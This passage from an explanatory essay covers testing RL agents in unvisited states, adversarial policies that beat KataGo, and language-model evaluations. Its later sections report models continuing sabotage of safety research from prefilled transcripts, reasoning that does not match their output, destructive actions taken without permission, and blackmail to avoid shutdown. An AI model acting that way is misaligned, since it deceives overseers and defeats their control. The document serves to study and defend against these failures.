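Each round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged, so the final policy is still a minimax-regret policy. The largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because the policy from the previous round is always one of the options. But the fixed behaviour may prevent it from falling as far as it otherwise could. If an ordinary maze looked exactly like a T-maze up to the first junction, the policy would have to toss a coin there too, even if turning left were always correct in that maze.

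Beukman and colleagues call the result Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret and compare it with refinements of Nash equilibrium. One of these is sequential equilibrium, which, as van Damme describes it, requires each player to hold explicit beliefs at every decision and act optimally given them. The new criterion imposes a similar condition, but only on sequences that can occur when the policy plays some level. If every level starts at Dock, the reckless robot still satisfies the criterion.

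Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates these steps with a series of level collections. It fills the first using prioritized level replay for a fixed number of training steps. It then starts another collection and rejects any level that the agent can't distinguish from those in earlier collections. A single network learns throughout, but only from the parts of an episode that look different from the earlier levels. In theory the process could need as many rounds as there are levels, but the researchers suggest a small number, such as four.

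They compared ReMiDi with ordinary regret-based training, giving both exact regret:

- *Mazes.* Ordinary regret-based training spent almost all its time on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on from the T-mazes and solved more of the held-out mazes. It also did better when the adversary could blindfold the agent, although the other method still solved many mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.
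- *Levers.* One of 64 levers earns 1 and the others earn −1. The agent sometimes sees which lever is correct, and when it doesn't, all rewards are ten times larger. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret when the answer is visible is at most 2. Both methods found the hidden lever about 1.5% of the time, which is as good as guessing allows. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, while the other method had almost never trained on such levels and failed.
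- *Simulated robots.* The adversary could set a walking task or ask for an arbitrary action that the agent had no way to know. ReMiDi's average walking scores for an ant, a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker were 257, 321, 193 and 344. Ordinary regret-based training scored −50, −19, 67 and 126.

The researchers designed these tasks to contain regret that no policy can remove, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how often. They acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical estimates of regret are imperfect. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve. Better estimates made training more robust in the three grid worlds, but the agent could see the whole maze there. A developer should therefore look for levels that the agent can't tell apart before working on a more accurate estimate.

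ReMiDi also has to check whether a given sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. The researchers could do this exactly in their environments, but that may be impractical elsewhere. Their theorems, like those for ordinary minimax regret, apply only once the agent and the adversary have reached equilibrium, which may never happen in training.

### What each criterion covers

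| Criterion | What it constrains | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest start-averaged return | behaviour in states the policy visits | episodes from the usual starts | behaviour in all other states |
| Best value in every state | behaviour in every state of the model | a known model or starts that cover every state, and a policy that can treat states separately | situations outside the model, and gains from commitment |
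| Best response to small mistakes | behaviour in states that some sequence of actions can reach | mistakes common enough to affect training | behaviour in states no policy can reach |
| Highest return on the worst level | return on the hardest level | no impossible levels | any return above that minimum on other levels |
| Minimax regret | the largest shortfall on any level | levels that expose the flaw, correct rewards and good estimates of regret | unvisited states, and levels with less regret than the unavoidable maximum |
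| Refined minimax regret | the largest shortfall, then the largest on the remaining levels | the same, and knowledge of which observations each level can produce | behaviour after sequences that never occur when the policy plays the levels |

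## Testing a trained agent in states it does not reach by itself

Even an agent trained under stricter criteria can act suboptimally in some states, so a developer has to test the finished agent. The usual test runs the agent from its normal starting states and averages the returns. The careful and reckless policies both earn 9 in every episode from Dock, so this test cannot distinguish them, however many episodes the developer runs.

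Performance evaluation is still the norm. Jordan and colleagues surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments used it. They point out that it can show that an algorithm worked well, but not why.

### A test in four steps

1. Produce states that the agent does not reach by itself. Letting someone or something else choose the actions gives off-policy states, and editing the simulator gives unreachable ones.
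2. Run the agent from each state and record its return, repeating the run if the policy or the environment is random.
3. Compare the return with a reference, which is what some other policy earns from the same state.
4. Find the cause of any shortfall, because different causes need different remedies.

The third step is the hardest, because the developer rarely knows V*. But V* at a state is at least the value H of any policy there, so the agent's gap is at least H − V(s). At Ledge, the reckless policy's value is −100. A reference policy that tosses a coin there has a value of −47.5, so the gap is at least 52.5. A planner that finds "back off" raises this lower bound to 105, which is the true gap.

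If no reference beats the agent, the agent's gap may be zero, or the references may be poor. To rule out a gap, the developer needs an upper bound on V*. For example, if no policy can earn more than 5 at Ledge and the agent earns 5, the agent has no gap there.

The conclusions we can draw from a test with no failures also depend on how the developer produced the states. If the agent passes in all of 100 states drawn independently by one method, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 3% of the states from that method. We can't conclude anything from this about states that the method cannot produce.

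### The Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018 with Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of line segments and earns a reward the first time it crosses each one. Five enemies move along the same grid on a fixed timetable, and touching one ends the episode. Every normal game starts from the same position. The researchers built a version of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could move the player and enemies and change the segments.

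The researchers tested a DQN agent, whose neural network estimated action values from the last four screen images. Its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. They then produced test states in eight ways. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of unreachable starting state, to see how much reward was possible from those states.

| Change | Class of state | What the researchers did | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline |
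|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | off-policy | let the agent play 100 to 900 steps, then took 10 or 20 random actions | – |
| Human starts | off-policy | let the agent take over 100 to 900 steps into a person's game | – |
| Agent swaps | off-policy | let the agent take over from a different trained agent at the same points | – |
| Segment added | unreachable | added one vertical segment | 94% |
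| Enemy shifted | unreachable | moved one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Enemies removed | unreachable | took away one to four enemies | 14% |
| Segments filled | unreachable | marked one to four segments as already crossed | 77% |
| Player moved | unreachable | started the player in a random free place, away from enemies | 90% |

The agent did worst when the researchers filled segments or moved the player. In one example, filling a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent with less to do. In both conditions, the agent mostly stood still and often finished an episode without crossing any segment.

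An operator could not have detected the problem from the network's value estimates. From the normal start, the estimates had small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network consistently overestimated its future reward, and the overestimates were largest where the agent earned the least reward.

After a run, a developer can compare the estimate with the actual return without knowing V*, so a large overestimate is a warning sign that is easy to detect. But an accurate estimate does not rule out a gap. If a robot at Ledge correctly estimates its return as −100 and drives on, its estimation error is 0 and its gap is 105.

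Witty and colleagues also tried to train agents that coped better. Stopping training earlier helped slightly, and so did some smaller networks. Taking 50 random actions at the start of each training episode helped most, nearly doubling the reward from human starts and from all five kinds of unreachable start. No action removes an enemy before play begins, so the agent must have generalised to states it had not trained on.

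A low score alone does not prove a gap, because some states offer little reward to any policy. The benchmark agents' scores indicate how much reward was possible. The benchmark agent for displaced players earned 90% of the baseline, so plenty of reward was available from those starts, and the original agent's failure there was a real gap.

The 14% for removed enemies probably reflects poor training of the benchmark agent rather than a lack of available reward. The enemies follow a timetable, so a route that avoids all five also avoids any four of them, and the player can cross the same segments as before. Comparing against such a weak benchmark agent can hide a large gap.

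The study covered one game and one type of agent, trained from a single starting position, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents fail. Its method remains more useful, although later researchers have automated the search for test states and compared agents with stronger references. For example, *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that systematically varies an environment's settings and gives each resulting task to a planner independent of the agent. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the failure is due to the agent rather than the task.

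### Proving that the agent could have done better

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) defines a bug as a state from which the tested policy does worse than another policy could. Earlier testing tools looked for any run that ended badly, even if no policy could have avoided that outcome.

A state can therefore be a bug even if the policy's action there is fine and the mistake comes later. Steinmetz and colleagues considered counting only states where the policy takes a bad action. But without discounting, a policy that never takes a bad action can still fail, for example by moving back and forth forever between two states next to the goal.

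Researchers tested neural network policies that solve planning problems such as stacking blocks. Their program begins with a problem's starting state and builds up a collection of test states. It repeatedly picks a state from the collection, takes up to five random actions and adds the resulting state. A biased version favors actions that lead to states where the policy needs many steps to reach the goal. All these states are reachable, because the program takes only legal actions.

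Confirming a bug exactly can be as hard as solving the original problem, so the researchers used cheaper checks that catch only some bugs:

- Try every sequence of up to two actions, then let the policy continue. If this gives a better result than the policy alone, the state is a bug.
- Give the policy's plan to a program that shortens plans.
- If every action can be undone, the goal is reachable from every test state, so any failure to reach it is a bug.

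The tests covered only problems that the policy solved from the normal start. In Scanalyzer, where the policy had solved all 50 problems, it missed a reachable goal from 4.0% of the test states that the unbiased search produced and from 28.5% of those that the biased search produced. In Blocksworld, the figures were 8.5% and 64.4%. The figures from the biased search measure how well it finds bugs, and they overstate how often a random disturbance would expose one.

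Two other domains show why testers should compare a policy's result with what is achievable from the same state, rather than only count failures. In Spanner, the policy failed from about 98% of the test states in the biased search, but none of these failures was a bug, because the random actions had led to states from which no plan could reach the goal. In Gripper, the policy always reached the goal, but the researchers found a more efficient plan from about 90% of the test states.

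A later paper, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), confirms bugs without solving the problem again. It compares pairs of states in which one is provably easier than the other. If the policy does worse from the easier state, that state is a bug. The same reasoning would work in Amidar, where an agent that earns less with four enemies than with five is playing worse than it could with four.

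*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) used a numerical version of this comparison. If the policy reaches the goal from state s at a cost of 5, and the best plan from state t has a cost at least 2 lower than the best plan from s, then the best plan from t has a cost of at most 3. State t is therefore a bug if the policy's cost from t is more than 3.

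They also tried new ways of steering the search, for example towards states where the policy takes a detour. The program scores a detour as

largest value, over pairs of states on the policy's route, of [cost of the policy's route between them − estimated cost of the cheapest route]

With exact costs, a positive score proves that the policy is suboptimal. The researchers again used only problems that the policy solved from the starting state. In Elevator, they proved that one type of network was suboptimal in 75% to 93% of the test states, depending on the search method. In Gripper they found no such states, although the earlier study had found many with a different implementation of the same type of network. The rates therefore describe particular trained policies. They also include cases where the policy took only one step more than necessary, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that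 the policy is dangerous.

### Finding the decision at fault

If a car hits a wall, every earlier state from which it could still have avoided the wall is a bug, but a developer who wants to repair the policy needs to know which decision made the crash possible. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as an action that can take the agent from a state where some policy guarantees safety to one where none does.

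The program has three parts. The first follows the policy from a normal start and picks unlucky outcomes of its actions until something unsafe happens. The second checks whether, from each state on that path, some policy would have stayed safe whatever the outcomes. The third works backwards along the path to find the faults. Most of the safety checks took a fraction of a second.

The program found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. The researchers deliberately chose unsafe policies, so this figure measures how well the program locates faults, not how common faults are. Unlike in the other tests, the policy chooses every action itself, so if the unlucky outcomes can really happen, it will reach these states in normal use, though perhaps very rarely.

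A developer can also use the bugs for training. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested policies at regular intervals during training and started some later episodes from the bugs they found. Among policies with similar rewards, this method led to clearly fewer bugs in two of six environments, slightly fewer in two and mixed results in the other two. High-reward policies became slightly less common.

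Because the returns were random, they ran the policy several times from an easier and a harder state, and counted the easier state as a bug if it gave the lower return in every pair of runs. If both states had the same distribution of returns, the easier one would give the lower return in all of ten pairs of runs by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. A tester who compared 1,000 such pairs of states would still expect about one false alarm.

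### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

An opponent that looks for flaws can find some that random disturbances miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. The training used only the attacker's own moves and took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

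The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won by steering the game towards unusual positions in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group. A human expert learned the method from game records and beat several strong programs with it.

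More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. That much search can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a newer version at a low search setting. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version at a much higher search setting.

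Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

- *More training from such positions.* An attacker won 56% of its games against a version of KataGo from May 2024, even though the program searched heavily.
- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* The final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting, with less than 5% of the program's training computation, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much.
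- *A different type of neural network.* An attacker won 78% of its games against it.

All three defended programs lost to variants of the original attack, although humans could handle the new positions about as easily as the old ones. The defences increased the compute needed for an attack. Protecting a program against any one fixed attacker took little compute, so a test that reused the old attacker would have made each defence look far better than it was. Developers therefore need to search for new failures after each repair. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), uses less compute to search for game settings in which a policy fails, and it does not train an opponent.

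### Why Go is a case of tiny weight

KataGo's failure resembles the reckless robot's, but KataGo's strategy was far from optimal even from its usual start. KataGo lost nearly all its games against the attacker, and every one of them began normally. If it had played a Nash equilibrium strategy, no opponent could have won more than half the games on average over the two colours, however strange the positions the opponent aimed for.

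The dangerous positions were possible in self-play but rare. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network learned a simple rule for judging groups of stones that works in more than 99.9% of cases, and saw too few exceptions to learn a better rule. The developer was more than 70% confident in this explanation, which also mentioned the type of network. However, Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in another type. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore such positions.

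Suppose such a position decides one self-play game in 100,000. Learning to handle it would then raise the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. An exact optimiser would still make this improvement, but it would be too small to distinguish from random variation even after a billion games. An attacker that steers every game towards such positions would beat the program almost every time.

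Adding weight to these positions helped. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the developer points out that they come in an enormous number of variations and that what the program learns from ordinary positions does not carry over to them well enough. A few hand-picked starting positions add weight to only a few of these variations.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the robot drives off when a tester sets it down at Ledge. The tester can look for the cause in four checks:

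1. Ask what a planner would do at Ledge under the written reward. If it also drives on, the reward is wrong.
2. Repeat the test in the training simulator. If the robot backs off safely there but falls in the real building, the transitions have changed. Its reverse gear may have failed, for example.
3. Train a copy of the robot with some starts at Ledge, then test it at both Ledge and Corridor. If it learns to back off at Ledge but now stops at Corridor, its policy may be unable to tell the two places apart.
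4. If the extra training works without harming behaviour elsewhere, find out whether the original policy ever reaches Ledge from Dock. If a slip can take it there, the weight was tiny. If nothing can, the weight was zero.

The fourth check needs a model of the transitions, because a state with no recorded visits may still have nonzero weight. A failure can also have two causes at once. The Go attacker changed the transitions by playing differently from KataGo's training opponents, and it led KataGo into positions that had too little weight in training.

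| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | The policy cannot reach the state from the usual starts, and training from that state fixes the behaviour. | Add training starts there, or make the agent stop and call for help if it ever arrives. |
| Tiny weight | The policy reaches the state only after a rare event, and extra training there fixes the behaviour. | Add varied training starts of that kind, then search again for new failures. |
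| Limited policy | Extra training there fails, or makes behaviour worse in another state. | Add a sensor, memory or network capacity. If that is impossible, decide which state matters more. |
| Wrong reward | A policy that is optimal for the written reward behaves the same way. | Correct the reward, check how it ranks the actions in that state, and retrain. |
| Changed transitions | The agent does well from the same state in the training simulator, but its actions have different results in use. | Update the simulator and retrain, and keep the agent out of the changed conditions until then. |

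## Language models: prompts as starting states

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is its starting state, each partial reply is a later state, and each token is an action. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each finished reply, and training raises the average score over a collection of prompts. That average is J, and the collection of prompts sets the start distribution μ. When the model works as an agent, for example by editing files and running programs, the state is the whole transcript so far, including its tools' results.

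A transcript only grows, so the model can't return to an earlier state, and only one route leads to each state. Behaving optimally from one prompt therefore never guarantees optimal behaviour in every state. The model can't reach a prompt that was left out of training, because it doesn't choose its prompts. An odd reply to a training prompt is off-policy, but the model gives every token some probability, so the reply has a tiny but nonzero weight. If a reply opens with ten tokens that each have a probability of 1%, the model writes that opening on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

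The mapping is loose in some respects. The same network chooses the tokens in every state, so training also changes the replies to prompts it never uses, for better or worse, as in linear control. Training stops well before J reaches its maximum, so a model can still reply badly in states that it visits often, and a bad reply does not by itself show that a state had no weight.

Developers also usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training began with. The policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty satisfies

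π(reply | prompt) ∝ π₀(reply | prompt) × exp(reward / β)

where π₀ is the initial model and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training makes a reply whose reward is 1 lower about 22,000 times less likely relative to the better one, but never impossible. For the training prompts, this objective has only one solution. For other prompts it leaves the reply as open as J does, because developers measure the penalty only on replies to the training prompts.

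### Copying good transcripts

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate good transcripts by raising the probability it assigns to each next token. Good transcripts contain few mistakes, so the model gets little practice in the states it reaches after making one.

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Suppose a learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an episode of H steps, and never recovers from its first mistake. It makes that mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain a bound that Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell published in 2010. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most the smaller of H and εH². The table shows the expected loss when ε is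 0.001.

| Steps in an episode | Loss if the learner never recovers | Loss if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by nearly 90 if the learner never recovers, and by 10 if it recovers immediately.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the training data include the states that follow the learner's own mistakes. The method did better than earlier methods on two imitation tasks and a sequence labelling benchmark.

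The guarantee for this method needs further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without any, no algorithm can avoid the factor H², even if the learner can consult the expert while it acts. The proof constructs a process in which errors in unfamiliar states must compound. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that a learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better. It also notes that if a certain error bound held in all states at once, errors would not compound and the loss would grow only in proportion to H.

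When a language model only writes text, its transitions are trivial because each token is added to the end. But the 2021 bounds also grow with the number of states, and the number of possible texts is enormous. In practice, whether a mistake can be reversed matters more. A model that writes a wrong line in a proof can still correct it, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it by admitting the mistake.

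### Errors in the model's own text

Even a reversible mistake does lasting damage if the model doesn't try to reverse it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is the answer 3. Tsui measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

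If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 75%. The model's behavior when the error is the user's serves as a reference policy in the test procedure for trained agents. The model could have written the same corrections in response to its own errors, so any shortfall there is a real gap.

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. The tasks ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems. Two commercial models had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

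Tsui inserted the errors, so these figures do not measure how often models fail to correct themselves in use. In a second test, Tsui took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected. When a user presented the same errors, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest are ambiguous, since the models may not have known the right answer.

The likely cause is the training data. Tsui counted words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". In five ordinary collections of training conversations, at least half of the examples contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%. The tests were about mathematics but more than 98% of those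 examples were not, so the model had learned a general habit of correcting itself. It still got most of the hardest problems wrong. It reached the right answer 23% of the time after an error in its own reply, compared with 30% after an error in the user's message.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no extra training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. So the models could make many of these corrections but did not start them on their own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did better after their own errors than after the user's. The headline figure therefore doesn't describe current reasoning models well, but it is good evidence that models trained to imitate polished answers get little practice at recovering from errors.

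Tsui suggests that reinforcement learning on final answers supplies the missing practice, because the model makes its own mistakes during training and earns the reward only if it recovers. But the model still has to make a given mistake often enough to learn from it. A developer can instead start some episodes from partial solutions that already contain that mistake, which is a restart distribution in Kakade and Langford's sense. This is unusually easy with text because any partial reply can serve as a start. For an agent, the developer also has to restore the files and programs as they were at that point. Training should reward only what the model writes after the restart, or it will also make the inserted mistake more likely.

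### How deep into a reply safety training reaches

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests creates a similar problem within a single reply. Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that such training mainly changes the first few tokens. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely reaches the later part of a harmful reply, so further training gives little weight to how it behaves there. If a harmful reply does get past its opening without a refusal, the model may continue it.

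Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on recoveries, in which a reply starts badly and then turns into a refusal. This is like teaching the Dock robot to back off once it is at Ledge. They also propose a constraint that stops later training from changing the first few tokens much. This is like keeping the robot away from Ledge, so it doesn't help once a reply has gone wrong.

Other training methods can also affect later tokens in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. It measures how strongly each method suppresses the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one, and the total was about three times as large with the staged method for all three models. This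 shows that the models became less likely to continue those replies, but not what they would write instead.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that when a model continues a harmful reply, it has often detected the harm but doesn't respond to it. Signs of harm inside the network grow stronger as the reply gets longer, but they are clear mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and much weaker in the text of the reply. This resembles Tsui's result, since in both cases the model has information that it doesn't use while continuing its own text.

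### Tests that begin partway through a transcript

Some developers now test for this by giving a model a transcript in which something has already gone wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes such a test by outside evaluators. They had each model continue work as an AI research agent, from a transcript whose earlier steps included small actions that compromised safety research. They then measured how often the model actively continued those actions.

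| Model | Actively continued | Did not actively continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 96% |

The last column may include models that reported the problem, repaired it or just went on with other work. Anthropic does not give separate figures for these, so the column does not show how often models corrected the problem.

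When Mythos Preview started the tasks itself, the evaluators found no case of it compromising the research. A test from the usual starting states would therefore have ranked it level with any other model with a clean record, but the test that started partway through a task ranked it behind two older models. Mythos Preview was also less open about what it was doing. In the cases where the models continued, the evaluators found that its reasoning didn't match its output 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6.

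How much this matters depends on how often such transcripts arise in real use. The evaluators caution that a model would first have to begin compromising research itself. But a model can also take over from another model or a person, so it could encounter such a transcript without having taken the earlier steps. The models may also have recognised the test. When asked to tell these transcripts from real ones, Mythos Preview was right 74% of the time, although it mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.2% of cases.

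A transcript that another model wrote may look strange to the model being tested, which could change its behaviour. Anthropic accounted for this in a separate comparison of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It collected real coding sessions in which one of the two models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut each session just before that action. Both models then chose the next action in their own sessions and each other's. Mythos Preview was less destructive whichever model had written the session.

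A model can also fail by stopping too soon. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to finish a half-done task that is hard to complete without side effects. The model fails if it takes a destructive action or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe way to finish. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and gave up too soon 0.5% of the time.

Later models did not steadily behave better after a bad start, even when their average behaviour improved. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, another AI model conducts long investigations of the model under test. In some of them, it first inserts harmful turns in the tested model's own voice. After these turns, Mythos 5 behaved about as badly as Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, although it was far closer to those two than to Sonnet 4.6 on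 overall misuse. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, which improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but became slightly more susceptible to inserted text.

### How far alignment training carries

A developer can add some wrong turns to training but can't list every situation a model will meet, so the model's behaviour in the others depends on how its training generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

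Claude 4 models sometimes took the unethical option. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the dilemmas required an agent to act. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in situations the safety training did not cover, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

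They then trained versions of Sonnet 4 on different data and measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| dilemmas like the tests, with replies that behave well | 30 million | 15% |
| dilemmas like the tests, with replies that also reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
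| advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model only gave advice and never had to act. The subject matter alone was not enough, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

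The difference was larger outside the three tests. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result there. Training on the dilemmas gave weight to the tested situations and corrected behaviour mostly in those. It also made the tests less useful, because a low score was no longer good evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

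Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show the effect of earlier training even more clearly. They trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models adopted different values in new situations. Earlier training can determine what a model does in situations to which its final training gives no weight, as it did for the robot that had already learned to avoid Ledge.

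The evidence that teaching models principles carries over to very different situations is still limited. Kutasov and colleagues used a few tests and audits, mostly with small and medium-sized models. They can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations those tests miss, and they say the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

One of their results also suggests that the training was only partly effective. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference remained when the researchers added high-quality examples, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.
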